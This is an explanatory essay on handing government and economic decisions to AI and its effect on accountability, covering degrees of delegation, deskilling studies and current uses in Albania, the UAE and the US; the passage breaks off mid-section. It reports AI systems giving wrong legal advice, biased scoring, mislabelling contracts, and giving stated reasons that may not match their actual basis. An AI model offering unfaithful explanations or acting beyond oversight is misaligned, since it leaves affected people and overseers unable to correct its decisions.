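# Handing public and economic decisions to AI: what happens to human accountability

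## What does it mean to delegate a decision, and what does accountability require?

Governments, courts, companies and armies have always delegated decisions to subordinates, and since at least the 1960s they have delegated some to computers. Early systems applied rules that people had written out in full. Later ones learned to score people from past records, and current ones can draft a ruling in ordinary prose or carry out a task of many steps without a person directing each one. Using software to make all or most of a decision about people or resources is usually called automated decision-making. People disagree about whether it improves decisions, and about whether anyone still has to explain them and correct them when they are wrong.

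Delegating a decision to a system means letting it advise on, prepare or make a decision that a person or body has the authority to make. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that whoever delegates assigns authority and responsibility as well as work, which raises the question of who answers for the outcome.

### Four degrees of delegation

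At the lowest degree of delegation, the system offers advice in the form of a score, forecast or summary, and an official makes their own decision. At the next, the system produces a finished decision that takes effect only if a person adopts it, but adopting this default is easier than changing it. At the third, the system's decision takes effect unless someone vetoes it. At the highest, the system decides alone, and a person looks at the case only if the affected party complains.

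A quick test of how much an arrangement delegates is whether decisions would still be made if every official went home for a week. They would continue if officials have only a veto, or not even that, but they would stop if the system advises or sets a default, because a person must then review or approve its output before it takes effect. Engineers call this having a human in the loop.

Other writers have proposed scales with more levels. Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of automation in 1978. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five, named after the role left to the user. The system contacts an "approver" only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission, and the paper warns that bored users give meaningless approvals. An "observer" has activity logs and an emergency off switch.

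The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to one-dimensional ladders of automation because they imply that every gain in automation reduces human control. He is right. A surgical robot automates a great deal and still gives the surgeon finer control of the incision, and a well-designed system might do the same for a benefits officer. But the person claiming a benefit, unlike the surgeon, does not control the system, and it still matters a lot to her whether a human has to act before a refusal reaches her.

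### What accountability requires

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they possessed. Today citizens call the authorities to account instead. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens (2007) recounts this history before giving a definition of accountability narrow enough to test.

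Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who is an official or an organisation, and a forum. The forum is a specific person or body the actor must answer to, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences such as fines, resignation or bad publicity, and the forum may also block or amend the decision.

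Bovens holds that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only providing information. He does not count transparency as accountability either, because an agency that publishes its source code makes scrutiny easier, but no particular person or body has yet questioned it. He also distinguishes accountability, which concerns past conduct, from control, which includes orders and incentives that steer conduct beforehand. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, he separates accountability as a mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the looser sense in which people praise an office for being "accountable".

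Moral responsibility is about whether a person deserves blame. *Designing Responsibility*, by the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017), sets out the standard view that people are morally responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped cause it and did not come from ignorance or compulsion. Negligent ignorance does not excuse them. Legal liability is about who must pay compensation or suffer a penalty, and Thompson notes that courts can fine an organisation whether or not it makes sense to call it a moral agent.

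Accountability, legal liability and moral responsibility often occur separately. A minister may have to answer to parliament for the mistake of a clerk the minister never met. An agency can settle a claim without explaining anything. A clerk who sends out a refusal knowing it to be wrong deserves blame even if nobody ever asks about it. The "responsibility gap" refers to harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed because nobody could foresee or control what a system did. This is a gap in moral responsibility, and a forum could still demand an explanation and a remedy from the agency that ran the system.

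### Many hands, and the move from officials to designers

Few officials in large organisations decide alone, remember why and take the blame, so it would be a mistake to measure AI against that standard. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many different ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. Staff turnover makes it worse. People leave before their ideas take effect, and newcomers follow rules made by people who have left, so an organisation's conduct comes from what Bovens calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

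He lists four ways for a forum to cope. It can hold the organisation itself to account, or the person at the top, or every member for the whole, or each member for their own part. The last is the fairest but requires the most investigation. Courts often prefer to hold the organisation to account, which spares them that investigation but also lets individuals escape notice.

Thompson thinks investigators give up too early on holding individuals responsible. He rejects the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" because if it cleared one official, it would clear all the others too, and nobody would be responsible. He concedes, though, that all the individual faults added together may still not account for the full harm. He therefore proposes making named people responsible for overseeing the organisation's design, so that someone is answerable for the next structural failure.

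Computers changed whose decisions matter. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) follows the Dutch office that awarded student grants. For a long time its officials judged each applicant, knew many of them personally and had enormous latitude. They might award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

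The office began to mechanise in the mid-1960s, first using computers to store records. Each step the computer took over forced the staff to standardise the step before it. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible, but they merely pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new Student Finance Act in 1986, clerks typed in the forms, and the computer decided and printed the letter. A person assessed the application only if the student lodged a formal objection. From around 1996 the typists began to disappear too, because applicants could enter their own data.

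Bovens and Zouridis find that discretion moved to the designers and legal staff who turn statutes into code, and who must decide what a vague term means or which databases to link. The administrative court rejected the way the designers of the grants system had coded the rules on travel expenses. Such a ruling can correct the rule for every student at once, which no appeal against one prejudiced official could do. But designers write rules, which is supposed to be the job of elected legislators, whereas the earlier officials applied them. Bovens and Zouridis therefore ask of the designers, "To whom are they accountable"?

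### What each kind of system leaves behind

The Dutch designers at least left rules that people could read, but other software gives people less to examine. Scholars often fail to distinguish between these kinds of system. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) coded 91 prominent papers on AI in government and found that 41% drew wider conclusions than the system under study could support.

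Fixed-rule software follows the rules its programmers wrote, so an expert can in principle trace a refusal to the line of code that produced it. But when thousands of rules intersect, they can become too complex for anyone to follow. Even a rule that is easy to understand can discriminate. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women on maternity leave.

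Statistical scoring derives its rules from past cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania rates a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, using a logistic regression, a simple formula whose weights an auditor can inspect. The weights show which facts raised a family's score, but not whether using those facts is justified. Even experts can't interpret more complex models, such as deep neural networks, by inspecting them, and must rely on approximate explanations constructed afterward. Amazon trained a recruitment tool of this kind on ten years of résumés and later scrapped it. The tool marked down applications that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports, and there was no single rule that Amazon could delete to correct this.

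A language model, the technology behind chatbots, produces reasons whenever someone asks for them. It therefore seems to leave the best record of how a decision was made, but that record may be the most misleading, because nothing guarantees that the reasons reflect the actual basis of the output. An outside company has usually trained the model, so the agency using it cannot inspect the training data or the design. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on such models, wrongly told businesses that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

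Agentic AI not only answers questions but also carries out many steps by itself. Its users typically give it loose instructions in everyday language, which, as *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) observes, leaves it more discretion over how to do the job. It leaves behind a log of steps, and there may be no single moment that anyone could call the decision. Agents can also delegate to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that each agent in such a chain may pass a request on without scrutiny, so that a small misunderstanding at the start spreads quickly to later agents. This is the problem of many hands again, except that software now does some of the work, and some of its steps, such as a payment or an email to an outsider, are irreversible.

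### One refused claim, four ways

Suppose a woman loses her job and claims unemployment benefit. Her old employer reported her last wages a month late, so the records show earnings in a month when she had none, and the office refuses her claim. However much of the decision was delegated, she is the first to suffer from the mistake, because she lives without the money until somebody reverses the refusal. The other consequences depend on the degree of delegation.

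Suppose the system only advises. It gives the claimant a high risk score, and an officer opens the file, believes the wage record over her payslips and refuses the claim. The officer can explain and reverse the refusal, and a superior can ask why the officer ignored the payslips. But the officer probably can't explain why the model picked this file. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a similar system for advance payments of Universal Credit. Since about 2022, according to a 2025 article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, a model trained on past fraud has scored new claims and flagged those above a threshold for staff to review. The missing explanation matters because the department's own fairness analyses indicate bias in whom the model flags, with differences by age, nationality, reported illness and couple status.

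An AI system can also set the default for a decision. In March 2026, Nevada's employment agency was preparing to use one this way for unemployment appeals, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* (2026). A referee would still hear the claimant. A Google tool would then review the evidence and the relevant law and draft a ruling, which the referee must sign. Officials expect the draft to take five minutes and the referee's review to add ten to thirty, compared with ten minutes to several hours for a referee working unaided. On those figures, the tool would save no time on the simplest appeals and the most on the hard ones, which would also take a referee the longest to check properly.

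There is therefore pressure towards automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Skip Daly, a state senator, described how this happens: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." The referee has full power to reject the draft, and if she signs it without noticing the late wage report, she is to blame. Her ability to explain the ruling depends on how much of the work she redid herself.

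Under a veto, most refusals go out unread. Rystrøm and colleagues describe fixed-rule benefits platforms in Florida, Texas and California where caseworkers often reviewed only a sample of outputs before the decisions became final. If the woman's case falls outside the sample, no caseworker will have seen it, so none can explain it, although a programmer might be able to. Once the letter is sent, only an appeal will reverse the refusal. The agency owes her the arrears out of public money, and no individual is likely to bear any cost. Sampling does have one advantage, which is that a caseworker who notices a faulty rule in one case, such as a rule that always puts wage records ahead of payslips, can protect everyone else it would have affected.

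When the system decides alone, the claimant has to start any correction herself. British law has permitted such decisions for more than a quarter of a century. Under the *Social Security Act 1998*, a benefit decision may come from an officer or from "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". That wording makes the officer responsible for running the computer, which does not mean the officer can explain why this woman got nothing. *Counsel* suggests that full automation with little human oversight may fall outside the section.

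Accountability then depends on contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed. Even small omissions can undermine it, as when the Netherlands automated its speeding fines in 1990 and left the collection agency's telephone number off the penalty notices. In South Africa, it took a think tank and a civil society movement to bring the case in which the High Court found the automated vetting of a relief grant unconstitutional and invalid, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The government has appealed. Some legal systems give people a right to human review, but a claimant who never uses it permanently bears the full loss from any error.

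### Two separate tests

Two tests apply to any of these arrangements. The first is whether outcomes improve, meaning that more decisions are correct, they come faster, and they treat like cases more alike than the officials' decisions did. The second is whether someone still answers for the decisions in Bovens's sense, to a forum that can ask questions and impose consequences.

Whether someone is accountable for a decision is largely separate from whether the decision is good. The Dutch official who gave a girl a smaller grant because she could sew made a bad decision, even though he answered to a superior who signed off his decisions and could have asked him why. The computer that replaced him had no information about her sewing. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies showing that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert systems fully supported them, but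 they could still ask who checked the designers. That research concerned systems built on explicit legal rules, so it is weak evidence about a language model that drafts rulings.

Nevada's contract requires that state workers judge the tool's decisions correct nine times out of ten. A comparison on old appeals could show whether that is better than the referees' record, but not who has to listen to a claimant in the remaining tenth of cases or whether that person can change the ruling.

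## What happened when people handed memory, calculation and navigation to tools?

Long before agencies automated benefit claims, people had handed part of their memory to writing, their arithmetic to machines, and finding and holding a course to satellite navigation and autopilots. These cases offer evidence on deskilling, which means people losing an ability because a tool now does the task for them. They also show who was still held accountable when the tool failed or its user made a mistake.

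### Memory

The best-known early complaint about deskilling comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*. The god Theuth, who invented letters, offers them to King Thamus as an aid to memory. Thamus replies that letters "will produce forgetfulness" because people who learn them will stop exercising their memories. He adds that the inventor of an art is the wrong person to judge whether it helps or harms its users. Socrates then raises a less often quoted objection, that a written text only repeats itself when questioned and so needs its author to defend it.

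Nobody measured what writing did to Greek memories, but its effect on accountability is easier to see. In Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, which New Learning Online excerpts in *Max Weber on Bureaucracy*, the modern office runs on written files, and the governed can appeal from a lower office to a higher one. Without a file, such an appeal would hardly work, since the higher office would have only two people's memories to go on. Socrates' objection still applies, though. A forum can see from a file what an official decided, but it needs the official, or a successor who understands the case, to answer its questions.

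Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner (2011) tested a modern version of Thamus's claim in *Google Effects on Memory*. Participants typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would save the statements later recalled fewer of them than those who believed it would erase them. When the computer filed statements in named folders, people remembered the folder better than the statement. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, pointed out that the study did not involve the internet, and that notebooks or friends might have had the same effect. The study is therefore better evidence about writing than about Google.

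Only some of the 2011 results have been reproduced. In one of the experiments, people were slower to name the colour of words such as "Google" after hard trivia questions, which suggested that the questions made them think of the internet. A large replication project failed to reproduce this in 2018. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, tried again with a design closer to the original, and his data from 89 people were five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. Later experimenters did reproduce the recall result, but only with participants who had first seen the computer save files reliably. Others found that people who saved one file before studying a second remembered the second better.

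People therefore seem to stop memorising what they trust a machine to keep, and to use the spare capacity for something else. That is sensible until the machine fails. This conclusion is much more modest than Thamus's claim, and the wider literature adds little to it. Gong and Yang's (2024) meta-analysis, *Google effects on memory*, pooled 35 comparisons and found a moderate effect. But it combined recall tests with brain measurements and people's confidence in their own intelligence, so the average is a poor measure of forgetting.

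### Calculation

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person. David Alan Grier's *When Computers Were Human* (2005) describes how observatories, armies and laboratories employed rooms full of them. They made mistakes, and Charles Babbage began designing calculating engines in the 1820s because the printed tables that navigators and astronomers relied on were full of errors. Electronic machines eventually did the work faster and better. The occupation disappeared, and most people lost their fluency in long calculation along with it.

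Responsibility hardly shifted when machines took over calculation from people. The engineers who used the figures still answered for them, and they could also check them. Before John Glenn orbited the Earth in 1962, he asked that Katherine Johnson, a mathematician at NASA, rework the electronic computer's trajectory figures on her desk calculating machine, and her results matched. Checking only protects people if an institution is willing to do it. The British Post Office was not willing, and it prosecuted branch managers based on data from its faulty Horizon accounting system.

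Pocket calculators raised the worry that students would lose their pencil-and-paper skills. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986), in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education*, reviewed 79 studies. Students who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons kept or improved those skills in every grade except the fourth (about age nine or ten), where sustained use seemed to hold average students back. Aimee Ellington (2003) reviewed 54 later studies and found that calculators did not hinder students' skills, even when students took tests without them.

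These results are reassuring, but schools kept teaching arithmetic. The reviews show that a tool does little harm to a skill that an institution keeps teaching and keeps testing without the tool. They are not evidence about workplaces that stop doing both, and the fourth-grade result suggests that people who have not yet learned the skill are most at risk.

### Navigation

People who use satellite navigation rarely practise finding their way, and schools don't test them on it. Toru Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) sent people on foot through unfamiliar streets. Those following a GPS device walked further, stopped more often and afterwards drew poorer maps than people who had been shown the route once by a guide. *Habitual Use of GPS Negatively Impacts Spatial Memory During Self-Guided Navigation* (Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot, 2020) tested 50 regular drivers and found worse spatial memory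 in those who had used GPS more. The researchers retested 13 of them three years later, and spatial memory had declined most in those who had used GPS most since the first test. This suggests that GPS use weakens spatial memory but doesn't prove it, because the retest was very small and the researchers could not assign anyone to use GPS.

The law has still held the driver responsible. In 2009 English magistrates convicted a man of careless driving after he followed his satnav up a steep footpath to the edge of a cliff.

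Aviation is the most instructive of the older cases because airlines automated heavily and skills suffered, but responsibility stayed fairly clear. Flying also became far safer. *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, 2024) puts the risk of death at one in 13.7 million passenger boardings for 2018 to 2022, compared with one in 350,000 for 1968 to 1977. Automation is only one of the causes, along with better engines, radar and training.

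Air France flight 447 is the accident people usually cite on the other side. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, as designed, while the captain was on a rest break. One of the two co-pilots pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

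According to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau (2012), the co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. This differs slightly from deskilling, because they had no such skill to lose. The stall warning was also misleading, because it stopped when the measured speed dropped very low and resumed when they correctly lowered the nose.

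Simulator experiments show more clearly what automation does to pilots. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, switched off the automation for 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control had mostly survived, even in those who seldom practised. They had much more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand and found that manual skills had declined, most of all among long-haul crews, who make few landings. They tied this decline to lack of practice. Casner and colleagues linked the weaker thinking skills to how often pilots' minds wandered from the flight while the automation was on, and concluded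 that keeping those skills may depend on staying actively engaged in supervising it. In both cases, automation leaves people to handle the rarest and hardest situations while making them less prepared to do so. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this one of the "ironies of automation".

European authorities responded to the accident by ordering airlines to replace speed sensors of the type that had iced up. To address pilots' weakness in manual flying, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines in 2013 to have them fly by hand more often.

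Several institutions kept responsibility clear. International rules make the captain responsible for the flight whether or not the captain is handling the controls. Recorders preserve the crew's voices and the aircraft's data, and an investigation bureau separate from the courts (in France, the BEA) has to explain what happened. Companies can also be prosecuted. Air France and Airbus were tried for manslaughter over flight 447, acquitted in 2023, and tried again on appeal in 2025. Even with these institutions in place, holding a company responsible can take twelve years. In September 2026 a Paris court fined the Spanish airline Swiftair 225,000 euros for manslaughter over a 2014 crash in the Sahel that killed 116 people. The BEA had traced the crash to iced-up engine sensors, which misled the automatic throttle. France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reports the families' relief "4,449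 days" after the crash.

### Endoscopists who got used to AI

The most direct test so far of whether AI has a similar effect on skilled professionals comes from colonoscopy. The endoscopist searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) followed four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. The software was then active on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from AI-free days in the three months after.

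Nineteen endoscopists, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, carried out 1,443 of these examinations. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

In the same study, the detection rate with the software on was 25.3%. A trial that compared only AI days with AI-free days would show a gain of about three percentage points from the software, although the centres had done at least as well before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some of the benefit in published randomised trials arose this way, because the doctors in the comparison group had got used to AI.

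There are good reasons for caution. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction* to the study, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the centres' workload rose from 795 examinations to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients off the waiting list, and those patients may have differed from earlier ones. Detection rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest at the start, as would happen if those high rates were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

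Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and wondered whether they had only changed their habits. A later trial supports him. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 Norwegian endoscopists who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 colonoscopies. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three phases. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and fell to 36.3% without it, which after adjustment was no different from their starting rate.

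Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using the software. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect fades once doctors stop using the tool. Their trial also has weaknesses, since three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study.

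On this evidence, AI probably makes experts less attentive before it makes them less able. If so, doctors may recover after a hospital withdraws the software permanently, but a sudden crash would leave them in the same position as the Polish doctors.

In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and attend to other things, much as people did with calculators and autopilots. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities they need when the tool fails or misleads. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Airlines and schools have used much the same remedies.

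### How far the comparison holds

Someone can check a tool's work on polyps, sums and compass headings. A pathologist can examine the tissue, Johnson could rework the orbit, and drivers soon notice when they are lost. The users had also chosen the goal, as when a driver picks a destination and the satnav picks the route.

Some government decisions also have a right answer that can be checked. In the unemployment example, payslips will settle whether the woman earned anything in the disputed month. But if she had resigned to look after a sick parent, and the law paid only people who had "good cause" to leave, a referee would have to weigh her duty to her family against the claims of everyone who pays into the fund. No record could settle that question, and an appeal body that disagreed would be making another judgement rather than correcting an error. A system that drafts such a ruling does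 part of the weighing, so it helps choose the goal as well as the way to reach it. The ruling also binds the claimant, who never chose to use the system.

Airline passengers don't choose the autopilot either, so a tool can affect people who had no say in its use and still leave someone accountable. But the pilots are on board with the passengers, and nobody can overlook a crash. A thousand people whose claims were wrongly refused may never hear of one another, which makes the errors easier to miss.

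An obvious reply is that societies have long trusted experts and civil servants whose judgements outsiders cannot fully check. No minister can verify every judgement a tax inspector makes, and few patients can check a surgeon's. Legislators write phrases like "good cause" so that officials will decide what qualifies, even though the people affected did not choose those officials. If such judgements were unacceptable in themselves, most of the civil service would have to be abolished.

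The reply is correct about that, but it leaves out what the trust depended on. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) describes the core of Weber's model as a professional, rule-bound and disciplined hierarchy of public servants with specific competences. An official's superior has usually done the same job, and can ask awkward questions about a decision and end a career over it. Nobody can discipline a model in that way, although an agency can discipline the people who run it. Allan Tucker of Brunel University, another of the Science Media Centre's experts, worried that a biased and unsupervised system could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale, while a prejudiced official harms only the people on one caseload.

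An agency could place its AI systems under the same hierarchy, with experienced officials questioning the drafts. This works only while those officials can still do the job themselves. A supervisor who has never decided a hard appeal unaided will struggle to tell a sound draft from one that only seems sound, so deskilling here damages accountability as well as performance. An employment agency that followed aviation's example would have its referees decide some appeals without the draft and record how well they did.

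## Which government decisions are AI systems making now?

Fixed-rule software has decided student grants and speeding fines for decades. Governments have given newer AI systems far fewer decisions than their announcements suggest. By December 2026, the most famous of these systems, Albania's AI "minister", had almost certainly not evaluated any tenders, and the United Arab Emirates had only just approved a strategy for its much larger plan. US federal agencies have gone further with less publicity, using AI to draft regulations, pick out contracts for cancellation and screen requests for medical care.

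### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's portal for online services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with Microsoft. The chatbot answers questions and helps people apply for services. This is useful in Albania, where people used to pay bribes to obtain documents and book appointments, according to the New York Times reporter Lara Jakes in *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*.

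In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella would join his cabinet and take charge of public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. He promised tenders that would be "100% incorruptible". When he played parliament a video of the avatar defending its own constitutionality, opposition members banged on their desks and the session ended after 25 minutes. They boycotted the vote that followed, and the cabinet's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber, as Fortune (2025) reported.

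The opposition had a legal point, because Article 100 of the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert, told DW that a minister is accountable to citizens, which an algorithm cannot be. The presidential decree appointing the cabinet avoided the problem by leaving Diella out. It made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". Albania therefore has no AI minister in law, although the government's website has presented Diella alongside the human ministers.

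The decree gives parliament a named person to question about Diella, which partly addresses critics' frequent complaint that nobody knows who would answer for its mistakes. But like the British law on benefits computers, the decree covers only the running of the system and does not specify who must explain to a losing bidder why she lost. Parliament is also poorly placed to ask questions. Verfassungsblog's *Accession by Algorithm* (2026) points out that the prime minister's office and AKSHI supervise the system, and that no parliamentary committee is responsible for it.

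Reports conflict on whether Diella has ever handled a tender. Verfassungsblog describes its job as "deciding the recipients of public tenders". Jakes quotes a December 2025 analysis from the German Council on Foreign Relations that credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. But Jakes also wrote, in January 2026, that Diella would "soon" be able to summarise bids, which means it could not yet do so. In October 2025, an IT specialist told DW that it was "just a chatbot".

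Rama's own words strongly suggest that Diella has not yet evaluated bids. On 17 November 2026 he presented a new model of centralised procurement in a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. He said that the government was now ready to start building the new electronic procurement system, and that Diella was being prepared for its part in it. Diella therefore cannot have evaluated bids on the new system. It may have been tried on the existing one, but Rama would have had strong reason to publicise such a trial, because a year earlier he had promised that a procurement process 95% powered by AI would be fully operational by the end of 2026, as Tirfax News reported. The new timetable is also unclear. In October the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said that AI would enter procurement that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do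 gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026), but an undated government page, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives her target as autumn of the following year.

Under the new model, a central purchasing body will buy on behalf of ministries and other public bodies. Diella will gather each company's details from more than 40 public registers, so that firms no longer have to collect certificates and officials can no longer tamper with them. It will also oversee how technical specifications are written, how price ceilings are calculated and how bids are assessed. Decisions will remain human, according to the government's summary of the speech, and Rama said in a statement on the government's website that a commission would continue to make the final decision, "based on all the information provided by Diella".

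Diella has not yet reached the lowest degree of delegation in procurement. The plan would put it at the first degree if it only assembles the file, and at the second if it ranks the bidders and the commission signs. In either case, the commission would be in a weak position if its only information came from Diella. Rama may want to go further. Six days before the speech, 24 Orë's *95% e shërbimeve online, synojmë një proces prokurimi tërësisht përmes inteligjencës artificiale* reported that he aimed for a procurement process conducted entirely through AI.

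Rama also gave figures that weaken his case for needing AI. He said officials negotiated 31% of procurement procedures directly, without an open call for bids, in 2012, but only 2.4% last year. If that is right, Albania achieved most of the improvement by ordinary means, before Diella handled any tenders.

Such figures would not reveal the kind of corruption that prosecutors now allege at AKSHI. In December 2025 they placed the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which drew on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that by August 2026 prosecutors had charged both with violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, but had not indicted them. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging the agency's tenders for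 a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. The suspect tenders do not include Diella's development, so the charges are not evidence that anyone has rigged the software.

They count against the idea that software removes corruption from a process. Software moves discretion from officials to designers, as it did with Dutch student grants, and designers can be bribed too. Prosecutors also suspect that in 2025 people kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders, and software that scored every bid fairly would not have protected him from that.

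### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE's plan is far broader. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said the government would use agentic AI to transform half of its sectors, services and processes within two years, and described AI as an executive partner. In late November his cabinet approved a strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, that will supply government bodies with models and tools. Seventeen companies and organisations were the first to join FedAI, according to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026). Mira, a "concierge agent" for government services, will follow in March 2027.

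The strategy's targets include training 80,000 federal employees in AI, halving the time that government operations take, and improving the "quality and accuracy" of their outputs by 90%. The last target is hard to interpret, because a process that already gets 80% of cases right cannot become 90% more accurate. It may refer to a cut in errors, or to something less exact. The headline target is also unclear, because an agency could "transform" a process by having an AI agent fill in forms or by having it grant licences. The target would count a trivial process the same as a sensitive one.

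UAE officials say that people will stay in charge. In October the minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, described a "balanced approach" that expands the use of agents while maintaining governance, responsibility and the protection of individuals. Sky News Arabia's *الإمارات تكشف لأول مرة عن "برج مراقبة الوكلاء" لمتابعة قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reported that this includes a "control tower" for following the agents' decisions. If people in the tower had to approve each decision, the agents would be at the second degree. But following decisions sounds more like the third degree, where agents act freely while people watch and can stop them. The difference matters more as the number of decisions grows, since a few supervisors cannot read millions of them.

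In April 2025, the UAE said it would use AI to help write and amend laws. Vincent Straub, a researcher at Oxford, told the Financial Times that language models still made things up and could not be trusted with the job. Models have improved a great deal since then, which weakens this objection somewhat. Keegan McBride, also at Oxford, observed that an autocratic government can make such sweeping changes more easily than a democracy can, and better models don't change that. The country's Federal National Council is advisory, and the rulers of the seven emirates appoint half of its members. No elected body can therefore make the cabinet answer for the programme, although an official may well have to answer to a superior for what an agent did.

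### The United States

The US government publishes an inventory of its AI uses, which makes it easier to study than the other two. The 2025 edition lists more than 3,600 uses in 57 agencies, over twice as many as the year before, according to the HKS Student Policy Review's *The Silent Algorithm*. The total shows how widely AI has spread, but it is a poor measure of how much agencies delegate to it, because a tool that transcribes meetings and a tool that helps to refuse benefits each count as one use. The inventory also leaves out the Defense Department, so it doesn't cover the use of AI to select military targets.

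The share of uses that affect people's rights or safety is more informative. When agencies published the 2024 edition, they put 227 of more than 1,700 uses in that category, or about 13%. In 2025 the White House budget office replaced the category with "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. The new definition depends on how much of the decision is delegated to AI, and each agency judges its own systems. An agency can describe a risk score as one factor among several even if its staff almost always follow it. The *Silent Algorithm* article adds that the people affected may never learn that AI played a part, so they are unlikely to correct the agency's description.

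Reporters or the agencies themselves have documented three uses that go beyond routine office work. One was a tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, could do without. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported in June 2025 that the tool was written by an engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team Elon Musk had led. A language model read roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract and labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable". The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands. By the time of the report, the department had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list. The department said its staff had reviewed them, and the engineer said that nobody should simply do what his code recommended.

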